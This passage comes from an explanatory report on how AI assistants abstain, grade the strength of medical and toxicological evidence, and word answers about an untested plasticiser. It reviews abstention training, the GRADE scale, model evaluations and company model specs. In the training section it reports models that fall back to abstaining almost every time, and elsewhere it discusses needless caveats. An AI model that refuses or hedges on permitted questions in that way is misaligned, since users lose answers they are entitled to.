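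It can also be hard to control how often such a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5, and in eight of nine cases the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 percentage points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that adjusting the abstention reward gives direct and effective control.

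*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Its reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c* for a safe fallback such as abstaining. Subtracting *c* from each reward and dividing by 1 − *c* gives OpenAI's rule with *t* = *c*, so the incentive is sound. Yet in a maze task, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always took the fallback when *c* was 0.3 or more, and almost never took it when *c* was 0.1. This training works by comparing attempts with different outcomes, and when a model abstains nearly every time, there are almost no differences to compare.

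Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of no error)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped solving problems gets a strong push to start again. One small model was trained at five levels of caution, each with its own sentence in the prompt. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. It also cut right answers by 3.1 percentage points, a loss of about one in seven, since the boldest setting got at most 21% right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

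| Method and test | Benefit | Cost in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Qwen3-8B (Li and Gu) | Correct abstention up from 47.8% to 78.7% | Answerable questions right: down from 92.1% to 90.0% |
| Training on one question, Qwen3-8B (Li and Gu) | Correct abstention up from 47.8% to 85.9% | Answerable questions right: down from 92.1% to 89.1% |
| Monitoring internal activity and prompting the model to abstain, Qwen3-14B (Liu and colleagues) | Correct abstention up from 54.2% to 78.2% | Answerable questions right: down from 66.6% to 65.0% |
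| Best threshold method, three small models (Zhang and colleagues) | 85% of withheld answers would have been wrong | 15% would have been right |
| Conformal threshold | A guaranteed limit on errors | Depends on the confidence score |
| R-Tuning, three small models (Zhang and colleagues) | Abstains without extra software | 3 fewer right answers per 100 questions than a threshold |
| TruthRL, three small models (Zhang and colleagues) | 84% of withheld answers would have been wrong | 16% would have been right |
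| Reinforcement learning with logarithms, AIME (Arora and colleagues) | Wrong answers down from 79.1% to 8.9% | 3.1 fewer right answers per 100 questions |

The tests differ too much to rank every method, but a prompt combined with a threshold is a sensible start because both require few resources and a developer can adjust them later. Training makes more sense for a reasoning model that identifies missing evidence but still gives a verdict, because it already has the information it needs to abstain.

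### Three reasons for "I can't say"

Suppose the owner of the box asks whether the plasticiser damages the liver, and the assistant replies, "I can't say." The studies may conflict, the model may not know of them, or no study may exist. Depending on the reason, the assistant could reply:

- Studies conflict: "Two long studies in rats disagree. One found liver damage and the other, at the same dose, found none. I can't tell which is right."
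- The model lacks knowledge: "I don't know whether anyone has tested this plasticiser's effects on the liver. I haven't searched the toxicology literature, and it may contain an answer."
- No study exists: "Nobody has published a study of this plasticiser's effects on the liver. An agency searched thoroughly this year and found none, so nobody knows whether it damages the liver."

After the first reply, the user could ask a toxicologist to compare the two studies. After the second, a search might answer the question. The third reply is the correct one for the lid.

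OpenAI's rule gives all three replies 0 points, so training on it doesn't favor the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete. AbstentionBench has the same limitation. Its "answer unknown" group covers any question without a documented, agreed answer, whether studies conflict or are missing. Its automated judge records only whether the model abstained. Tan and colleagues use a judge that separates "this question is unanswerable" from other refusals, but it doesn't check whether the question really is unanswerable.

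Some researchers also check whether a model abstains for the right reason. Liu and colleagues asked their models to explain each abstention. With their method, Qwen3-14B abstained on 78% of the unsolvable problems but explained why correctly on only 69% of them, so about one abstention in eight came with a wrong reason. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model both for abstaining and for naming the missing information. They could do this because they knew what was missing from each question. For a chemical, the trainer would need to know which studies exist.

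With that knowledge, a developer could also apply the threshold rule to the assistant's reason for withholding a verdict, because falsely saying that nobody has published a study could stop a user from finding a real warning. At *t* = 0.9, an assistant that is only 80% sure no study exists would lose a point on average by saying so, so it should say that it doesn't know whether one exists.

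## Whether models can report how strong the evidence is

Nobody has studied the plasticiser in the lid, so there is no evidence about it. Most products people ask about have some research behind them, perhaps one small trial or a few studies in rats, and an assistant has to tell the user how strong that evidence is. Doctors face the same task and have standard scales for it.

### How medicine grades evidence

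GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a widely used scale, sorts the evidence for a particular effect into four levels of certainty, each with its own wording. The middle column of this table follows *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026).

| GRADE level | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | "The drug causes headaches." |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | "The drug probably causes headaches." |
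| Low | "May" or "might" | "The drug may cause headaches." |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | "It is very uncertain whether the drug causes headaches." |

The starting level depends on how researchers ran the studies. Randomised trials start at "high" and other studies start lower, as *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) explains. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem, listed in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026):

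- risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting
- inconsistency, when studies disagree
- indirectness, when the studies involved different people, doses or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when there are too few patients to pin down the effect
- reporting bias, when researchers have probably left some results unpublished

A serious problem typically lowers the grade by one level. Suppose five randomised trials of a drug found no liver damage, but all five were small and included only adults. If a parent asks about a child, the evidence drops from high to moderate for indirectness, then to low for imprecision. The assistant should then say that the drug "may not" damage the child's liver.

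GRADE can only rate evidence when there is at least one study. Of the 65 medical questions that Gumus used to test AI models, 64 have one of GRADE's four levels and one has the separate label "no evidence", which means there was nothing to grade. That label sounds similar to "very low", but a question with several bad trials could be rated "very low".

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening tests and other preventive care, grades services by letter. It recommends services graded A or B and suggests offering those graded C selectively. It advises against services graded D because it is at least moderately certain that they do no good overall or do more harm than good. An I means that the evidence is insufficient to judge. A screening test gets a D if large trials show that it doesn't save lives and leads to needless operations, and an I if nobody has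 run a decent trial. The grades therefore distinguish evidence against a service from a lack of evidence, which IARC's Group 3 does not.

### What models state and what their activations contain

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models can grade the evidence behind short medical claims. It used 20,611 claims with known grades and 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Some were general models, some had extra medical training, and some were trained in step-by-step reasoning.

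Each model graded claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Tayebi Arasteh also recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence, and trained a linear classifier to predict the grade from them. This classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score each grade. It learned the weights from 14,425 claims and was tested on 3,093 others.

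| Method | Grades right |
|---|---|
| Model states a grade | 22.2% |
| Model states a grade after seeing eight examples | 21.8% |
| Linear classifier reads the activations | 47.1% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% |

The first three figures are medians across models. The study excluded six of the 22 models from the comparison because, without examples, they either ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade.

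The last row isn't in the study but follows from its numbers, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims have the grade "low". The typical classifier did slightly worse than always answering "low" would, and only two of the 22 did clearly better. The classifiers still learned something, because their median AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The grades the models stated had almost no correlation with the true ones.

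Tayebi Arasteh then found that the classifiers had mostly learned vocabulary. A program that only counts words and fragments of words in each claim reached an AUROC of 0.79, better than any classifier that read activations. Adding the activations to the word counts made the result worse. The smallest model gave the best activation-based classifier, which would be odd if the classifiers were detecting an understanding of evidence that improves with model size.

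The signal also failed to transfer. The claims came with three grading systems, and a classifier trained on two of them scored 0.52 on the third, about the same as guessing. On held-out medical topics, scores ranged from 0.39 for excessive drinking to 1.00 for heart disease. The high scores came from topics whose claims nearly all had the same source, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the source. These results give no reason to expect a classifier trained on medical claims to work on claims about plasticisers.

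Another check tested whether the classifiers had simply learned to spot true claims. In a set of claims where grade and truth were unrelated, the pattern that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance. This fits the distinction between evidence strength and truth, but it is weak evidence because only two grades remained in that set and they came from different sources, so the pattern may have tracked the source. Pushing a model's activations along the grade pattern while it was writing also changed the certainty it expressed no more than pushing them in a random direction did.

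### Was the question fair?

The low score for stated grades is partly due to the question itself. About 96% of the graded claims are findings of single trials from Trialstreamer, a database that software compiles from trial reports. The software estimates how likely each trial is to be free of serious bias. Tayebi Arasteh labelled the best quarter of the trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

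A claim such as "the drug reduced headaches compared with placebo" doesn't show which quarter its trial belongs to, and even a doctor would have to read the paper to tell. A classifier that sees thousands of graded examples can learn which words tend to go with each quarter, but a model that sees eight or none has little chance. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some training might narrow the gap.

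The models are also small and old by current standards. They include Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, all from 2025 or earlier, and the study tested no closed models. The study is good evidence that small open models shouldn't grade a claim from its wording alone, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a current assistant can grade a claim when given the papers.

The study's grading scale is its biggest limitation for the question of untested substances. To fit different grading systems together, Tayebi Arasteh put the Task Force's D ("shown not to help") and I ("not known") grades into one class, "very low". The study therefore can't show whether models distinguish between the two.

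The D claims don't really belong at the bottom, since the Task Force needs fairly good evidence to advise against a service. The study also puts insufficient evidence in two places, because it classes the "insufficient evidence" finding of a sister panel, which evaluates community health programmes, as "low" instead. The D and I claims would be easy to separate, because the study's truth labels already mark D claims as false and I claims as uncertain, but 19 D claims and 49 I claims are too few for a convincing test.

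### Models against systematic reviews

Systematic reviews allow a better test. Reviewers search for every study on a question, weigh the studies together and state a conclusion, often with a GRADE level. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, publishes thousands of these reviews.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about what the reviews had concluded. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and there are five possible answers. Three of them correspond closely to distinctions that matter for the plasticiser:

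- "No difference" means that the reviewers compared the treatments and found none.
- "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion.
- "Insufficient data" means that no study had looked at this outcome for these treatments, or none had enough data to analyse.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. On average, the models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data". The score on "insufficient data" is mildly encouraging because the researchers supplied studies of the same treatments that had measured something else, or of the same outcome with a different comparison, much like a search for the plasticiser that returns only related pages.

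Every model did poorly on "uncertain effect". Models rarely chose it, and even the better ones often confused it with "no difference". In one case, reviewers asked whether daily testing of pupils exposed to COVID-19 led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. They called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval included both a rise and a fall. DeepSeek V3 was given the same study and answered "no difference", making the old mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. None of the other 23 models got it right either.

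Models also matched the reviews less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as weaker. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own pointed to the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. When none do, a reviewer has to decide that the studies don't justify what they seem to show.

Models do worse when they aren't given the studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked GPT-5 to answer questions about more than 8,500 Cochrane reviews from memory. It answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but chose the right one of five labels for the quality of the evidence only 38.8% of the time.

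It did worst where the right answer was "no evidence". GPT-5 recognised only 37% of these cases, and when it did answer "no evidence", it was right 30% of the time. So a user who hears from such a model that there is no evidence should usually expect a review to have found some. (Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the questions and reference answers. In a manual check of 100, 86 were fully consistent with the review.)

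GPT-5 was also less accurate on obscure topics, answering 59% of questions correctly for the least cited reviews and 79% for the most cited. It is therefore likely to be less accurate on questions about a minor plasticiser. However, supplying the review's abstract raised accuracy above 90%.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (June 2026) compared Cochrane's conclusions with whole conclusions written by newer models that could search. GPT-5.1 contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one fact in 84% of its conclusions. A long conclusion has more chances to include an error, so this doesn't mean that 84% had the wrong overall message. OpenEvidence, a commercial search tool for doctors, had the best balance of accuracy and completeness, but the reviews supported only about 60% of the facts in its conclusions.

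### The right grade with the wrong words

Gumus's November 2026 test separately assesses the grade a model names and the words it uses. Four open models searched the medical literature to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Each model tried each question three times, and another language model scored the answers against a checklist.

The models nearly always named a suitable grade and were more than one level off in only 2% to 4% of attempts. Allowing one level of error is generous, but always answering "moderate" would have been more than one level off on 10 of the 65 questions (15%).

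The wording was wrong much more often, in 19% to 33% of attempts depending on the model. In 92% of these failures, the answer still gave an acceptable grade. For example, an answer might rate the evidence as "low certainty" but state that the treatment "makes little or no difference", without "may". The wording was too strong in 78% of the failures.

| Certainty according to the review | Attempts with the wrong wording |
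|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

The models usually handled the two ends of the scale correctly, perhaps because a plain statement and an admission of ignorance are both easy to write. They had trouble with the middle levels, where only a word like "may" marks the difference. A reader who sees only the first sentence of the answer misses that word.

Searching for better sources wouldn't fix this, because 18% of the answers from models that had read the Cochrane review were still worded too strongly. Nearly half of the cases counted as too strong used a plain "little or no difference", and Gumus leaves open whether that wording should count as an overstatement. For safety questions it surely should. A patient who reads "The drug makes little or no difference to liver damage" would take it to mean that the liver is safe, even if the claim rests on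 one small trial.

Most of the models' success with grades came from copying. In more than four-fifths of attempts, their search found the Cochrane review, which states its own grade. Gumus therefore reran 40 of the questions, hiding the reviews and anything published after the reviewers' own search. Average scores on those questions fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57, partly because models sometimes kept searching until they ran out of steps and never answered. In 28 answers examined by an AI coder, the main fault was too little certainty in 11 and too much in nine. These aren't typical rates, because the sample favoured low-scoring answers.

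Doctors haven't yet checked the scoring. When a second language model scored the same answers, the rate of wrong wording was almost the same, 27.7% compared with 26.3%. Gumus didn't test frontier models, which may well make fewer of these errors.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

If a model's confidence tracked the quality of its evidence, an assistant could report that confidence instead of grading the evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether it does by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asking for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

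| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| A correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of that explanation | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| The explanation plus denials of half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| An explanation for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| A false explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |

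Good evidence raised confidence and false evidence lowered it, as they should, but the changes were small. GPT-4o was 92.5% confident with no evidence and more confident with half an explanation, so a user who saw "95% sure" couldn't tell that half the evidence was missing. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence by six points, though it should have had no effect. Denying half of a correct explanation barely changed confidence.

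Kim and colleagues also wrote pairs of explanations that gave the same correct answer but differed in reliability. One might cite a respected authority and the other an anonymous online post, or one might describe a controlled experiment and the other something a witness saw. Both models stated higher confidence when given the more reliable version, but their accuracy and calibration didn't always improve.

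So a model's stated confidence partly reflects the strength of the evidence. It also reflects everything else that makes the model confident, including what it remembers from training, and the user sees only a single combined number. The questions were science questions with known answers, and both models are now well behind the best current ones. But even a perfectly calibrated model can give the same probability for a studied substance and an unstudied one.

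### Asking, reading activations or filling in a form

A developer who wants an assistant to report evidence strength can ask the model for a grade, read its activations, or have it fill in a form about the studies it has found.

Asking the model how strong the evidence is takes the least effort of any method, but the results depend on what information the model is given. It works fairly well when a reviewer has already published a grade that the model can copy. Without one, the model may still be able to rank evidence roughly. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o-mini rate the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged about 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations based on the best evidence, and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order is right, but a user who saw "3.7 out of 5" would be unlikely to guess that the recommendation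 could rest on expert opinion.

The case for reading activations is weaker. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, a classifier that reads activations could flag claims with weak evidence with an AUROC of 0.69, which might help someone decide which claims to check first. But a classifier that reads only the text does about as well. Outside developers also can't see the activations of closed models, and the activation classifier didn't transfer between grading systems, so toxicologists would need thousands of graded claims of their own.

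With a form, the model records facts about each study, such as its design, its size and how directly it bears on the question, and these entries determine the grade. In *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric brain imaging, the model reads a paper and fills in such a form, entering an overall quality level and a rating for each of GRADE's five problems.

Models fill in some fields well and others badly. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models agreed with Cochrane's reviewers 75% of the time on whether a trial had randomised its patients properly, but 50% to 57.5% of the time on whether patients and staff had departed from the planned treatment. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that the most consistent human reviewers agree with each other roughly 80% of the time, and that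 some agree less often than ChatGPT-4o's overall ratings agreed with human ones. ChatGPT-4o's agreement was below 80%.

Simple yes-or-no fields seem easier for models. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a model judged the methods of systematic reviews and was more than 80% accurate on every item. When it assessed the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed.

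Errors in separate fields make the overall grade less accurate. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested software that derives a GRADE level from a few such fields, using 115 Cochrane reviews. The software was 97% accurate on the number of participants, 73% on risk of bias, 90% on how much the studies disagreed and 98% on the quality of the review, but its overall grade matched the human one only 63.2% of the time. If the errors were independent and any one of them made the grade wrong, we would expect a match about 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98).

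Polzak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against forms. Their second prompt asked models to summarise each study's design and size and assign it a level of evidence before answering. It helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. One possible reason is that the models answered from their own summaries, which may have left out numbers they needed.

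Researchers who are building an AI tool for GRADE argue in an article for EBHC Conference that models can't yet replace the judgement involved. A person still has to specify details such as the exact question, where to find patients' baseline risk, and the threshold against which to rate certainty. More favourable results also call for caution, because *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies in this field rarely include safeguards that outsiders can verify.

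Forms therefore haven't been shown to produce better grades than asking for a grade, but people can check them. A user can look up whether a study really had 40 rats, but can't do much with "low certainty". A form can also make a missing study obvious, if it has a place to record one.

A designer can easily leave out an option for missing evidence, as Brain AI Scientist's form does. The form allows "unclear" for publication bias, but inconsistency must be low, moderate or high, even when there is only one study and nothing to compare it with. Overall quality ranges from high to very low, with no entry for "none". That is reasonable for rating an existing paper, but an assistant that used the same form for the plasticiser would have to rate evidence that doesn't exist, and would probably choose "very low".

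For the lid, the first field should be the number of adequate studies of its plasticiser and the harm in question. If there are none, a fixed rule should enter "unassessed" and skip the grade. The next table compares the lid's plasticiser with a hypothetical one that has been tested.

| Field | Lid's plasticiser, liver damage | Tested plasticiser, liver damage |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate studies of this substance | 0 | 2 |
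| Design | None | 90-day feeding studies |
| Size | None | 80 rats in each |
| Result | None | No damage in either |
| Directness | No direct evidence | Right substance, but rats and only 90 days |
| Studies of relatives | 2 | Not needed |
| Entry | Unassessed | Low certainty that it is harmless |

Studies of related chemicals need their own field. Otherwise, the assistant could count them as indirect evidence about the plasticiser and lower the grade to "very low", and the user would think that someone had tested the plasticiser badly. The entry in the first field should be zero only if the sources searched cover the published research. If they don't, it should be "not known whether anyone has tested this".

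## Wording a missing assessment so that readers understand it

When the form's first field is marked "unassessed", the assistant has to explain that in a sentence to someone who will never see the form. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people read statements about weak or uncertain evidence. Most of these experiments used news articles and public health messages rather than answers from an AI assistant, so the results may not fully carry over.

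### Labels for weak evidence

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans one of several versions of an infographic on how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions had a label for the quality of the evidence. People who saw the label "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no label (*d* = 0.25) and thought eye protection was less effective (*d* = 0.19). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 means that about 60% of people who saw "low" gave a rating below the no-label average, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

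The label "high" made no clear difference, so people who hear nothing about the quality of the evidence seem to assume that it is good. Because the sentence "there is no evidence of harm" has no label either, readers will probably assume that somebody did decent research.

The same four researchers tested a third label in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (2022), which reports three experiments with 6,489 people. Telling readers that the quality of the evidence was uncertain lowered their trust about as much as telling them it was low, even when the label came with a reason. So a short label may not be enough to help readers distinguish "bad studies" from "nobody knows".

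An assistant also has to be careful about which claim it attaches the label to. In the infographic, weak evidence counted against a benefit. An assistant could describe the same two small studies as weak evidence of liver damage or as weak evidence of safety. A user may well worry less about the liver after reading the first description, but may worry more after reading the second.

The phrase "no evidence" can mislead in either direction. In April 2020, when scientists had barely had time to look, the World Health Organization tweeted that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from catching it again. After the tweet caused concern, the organisation explained that it expected most infected people to develop some protection. Cummings's participants mostly judged "no evidence" claims sensibly, but they had read how much research had been done.

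### Words and numbers

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. They added either a numerical range or a verbal statement of uncertainty to short news texts, some of them on contested topics such as immigration. Ranges reduced trust only slightly, and verbal statements reduced it more. People's prior beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

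A 2023 follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found the same pattern for trust in the information. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the source in one experiment but not in the other. The paper advises against replacing a known range with a general remark such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

Both papers concern measured figures. Nobody has measured the plasticiser's effect on the liver, so an assistant has no range to give, but it can still be specific by naming the missing study. Extrapolating from the papers, this seems likely to help for the same reason a range does: it tells the reader what is unknown and how much.

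Admitting gaps doesn't have to reduce trust. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that disclosed risks and uncertainties. They found the balanced message as trustworthy as the persuasive one on COVID-19 vaccines, and more trustworthy on nuclear power.

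### When the assistant hedges

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

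This makes the answer about the plasticiser hard to word. "I'm not sure whether it's safe" sounds as if the problem is the assistant's own ignorance. "Nobody has tested it" is more accurate, but it is closer to the impersonal wording that had less effect. "I searched and found no study" might combine the advantages of both, since it is in the first person and also describes the research. But Kim, Liao and colleagues studied doubt about answers that exist, so their results don't settle which wording works best here.

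Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. Users overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's own confidence, the gap between users' confidence and the model's narrowed, and users could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

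A long, well-organised page about phthalates could make the owner of the box more confident about the lid, even if it contains no facts about the lid's plasticiser. An answer about an untested substance should be short and mention the missing assessment early.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Models should also not take a perspective merely because they think the user wants to hear it. This matters when users hope to hear that a box they already own is safe.

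The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier had a detailed section on uncertainty. A model should generally express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. The section listed five causes of uncertainty:

- limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning
- outdated information
- doubt about what the user wants
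- limits inherent in the world, such as private information
- predictions about the future

The list doesn't cover questions that scientists could answer but haven't studied. The first and fourth causes come closest, but the first suggests that the model lacks information others have, and the fourth suggests that nobody could find out.

The 2025 version also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. So if the plasticiser happens to be harmless, "it's probably safe" ranks above giving no verdict, even if the model was guessing. But another passage counts deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. A model that notices there are no studies and writes only "probably safe" would arguably be doing that.

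OpenAI has revised the text several times since. Its *Model Release Notes* report that the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification about premises could help when a user writes, "Since this lid has been tested, can I microwave it?"

Newsroom America's account of the October revision mentions nothing new about missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the new text probably still omits this guidance. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stresses that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't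 explicitly address, and an untested plasticiser seems to be one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic published its equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. It asks Claude to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to volunteer information that a user would probably want. It also asks Claude never to create a false impression, including through technically true statements or misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating it). "There is no evidence of harm", said of an untested plasticiser, is technically true but has a misleading implicature, so this rule fits the problem better than anything in OpenAI's 2025 list. But it is a general rule about deception, and the constitution doesn't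 treat missing research as a separate case, so a model would have to recognise for itself that the familiar phrase misleads.

### The answer about the lid

A good answer has six parts, which the table fills in for the lid.

| Part | For the plasticiser in the lid |
|---|---|
| What the assistant looked for | Toxicity studies of this substance, under its name, synonyms and registry number |
| Where it looked | PubMed, a large index of medical research, and EFSA's published opinions |
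| What it found | Studies of two relatives and none of the plasticiser |
| What has not been studied | Every harm, as far as the search can show |
| What the relatives suggest | Possible harm to sperm production, through a shared acid |
| What to do meanwhile | Keep hot and fatty food away from the lid |

A typical bad answer might read:

"There is no evidence that this plasticiser is harmful, and it is approved for use in food packaging. More research is needed, but I'm fairly confident that your box is safe."

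A better one takes three sentences:

"I searched PubMed and EFSA's opinions today, by name and registry number, and found no toxicity study of this plasticiser, so I can't tell you whether it is safe. A closely related substance reduced sperm production in rats, probably through an acid that both substances release in the gut, so this one may do the same. Until someone tests it, you could keep hot or fatty food from touching the lid, because heat and fat draw out more plasticiser."

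The second answer replaces "There is no evidence" with a description of the search, so a user can see that the assistant found no studies, rather than studies that found no harm. The assistant writes "found no toxicity study" instead of "nobody has tested it" because it searched only two sources, which don't cover all research.

The revised wording leaves out the statement that the substance is approved. That statement may be true, but many readers would take it as proof of testing, and EFSA last assessed the risks of most authorised plasticisers more than 20 years ago. If the user asks about approval, the assistant can explain when the authorities last reviewed the substance and what data they had.

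The assistant replaces "More research is needed", which is true of almost everything, with the particular kind of study that is missing. It also removes "I'm fairly confident" from the first sentence, because that confidence could come only from knowledge of plasticisers in general. It writes "I can't tell you whether it is safe" there instead, so that someone who stops reading early will still see it.

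The bad answer didn't mention the related chemical, so it left out the only relevant toxicology. The new sentence about that chemical uses "may" to mark a prediction. The advice at the end is also new, and is useful whether or not the plasticiser turns out to be harmful.

### Warnings about everything

Someone could accept all this and still think it would work badly in practice. Most of the 4,283 chemicals in plastic packaging lack basic hazard data, and people own many other things. An assistant that mentioned every gap would add warnings to its answers about cling film, shampoo and sofas. Some users would worry about products that are mostly harmless, and the rest would learn to skip the warnings, including the few that mattered.

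Good evidence for the second problem comes from hospitals and clinics, where software shows doctors reminders and alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. It also fell as more of the reminders were repeats, which is relevant here because a warning that "Nobody has tested this" would be repeated very often.

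Saying that a product is untested can worry readers needlessly, because people tend to prefer a known risk to an unknown one, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. A user could choose a product with a small proven hazard over an untested one that is probably fine. Users also complain about unnecessary caveats. OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced them in response to user feedback, and Anthropic's constitution lists them among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

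Much of the objection, though, is about gaps that nobody asked about. If the owner of the lunch box asks whether the plasticiser is safe, the assistant should say that it hasn't been tested, because leaving that out to spare them worry would mislead them. If they ask how long soup keeps in the fridge, the assistant has no reason to mention the untested plasticiser in the lid. Questions such as "Which lunch box should I buy?" fall in between, and the assistant has to decide whether the gap is worth mentioning.

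The threshold of toxicological concern gives a rough cut-off for how much exposure makes a missing assessment worth mentioning. If 0.05 milligrams of the plasticiser reaches the food each day, as in the earlier example, a 60-kilogram adult is below the threshold and the assistant can leave the gap out. But the threshold depends on body weight. For a 10-kilogram toddler it is 0.015 milligrams a day, so the assistant should mention the gap to a parent buying the same box. An assistant will rarely know how much plasticiser migrates into the food, but it can ask whether the plastic touches hot or fatty food and who will be eating from it.

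A missing test for skin irritation matters less than a missing test for harm to a fetus, since a rash will usually warn the user and clear up. OpenAI's 2025 advice is likewise to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm, but that is a policy and not evidence that it works. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour more when they described a severe danger. Most of these messages were about established dangers, so an assistant that used the same tone for an untested chemical would overstate the evidence of harm.

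Telling buyers that a plasticiser is untested is more useful when they can choose a tested alternative. In the example with 1,000 plasticisers, an untested one had a 20% chance of damaging the liver, and one that had passed the test had a 5% chance. If the shop also sells a box made with a plasticiser that passed, the buyer can cut the risk by three-quarters by choosing it. If every box contains an untested plasticiser, the warning gives the buyer no reason to choose one over another. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages worked better when they assured people that they could do something effective about the danger.

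These considerations can conflict. When the possible harm is severe and the exposure is high, the assistant should mention the missing assessment even if there is no tested alternative, because the user might prefer to do without the product.

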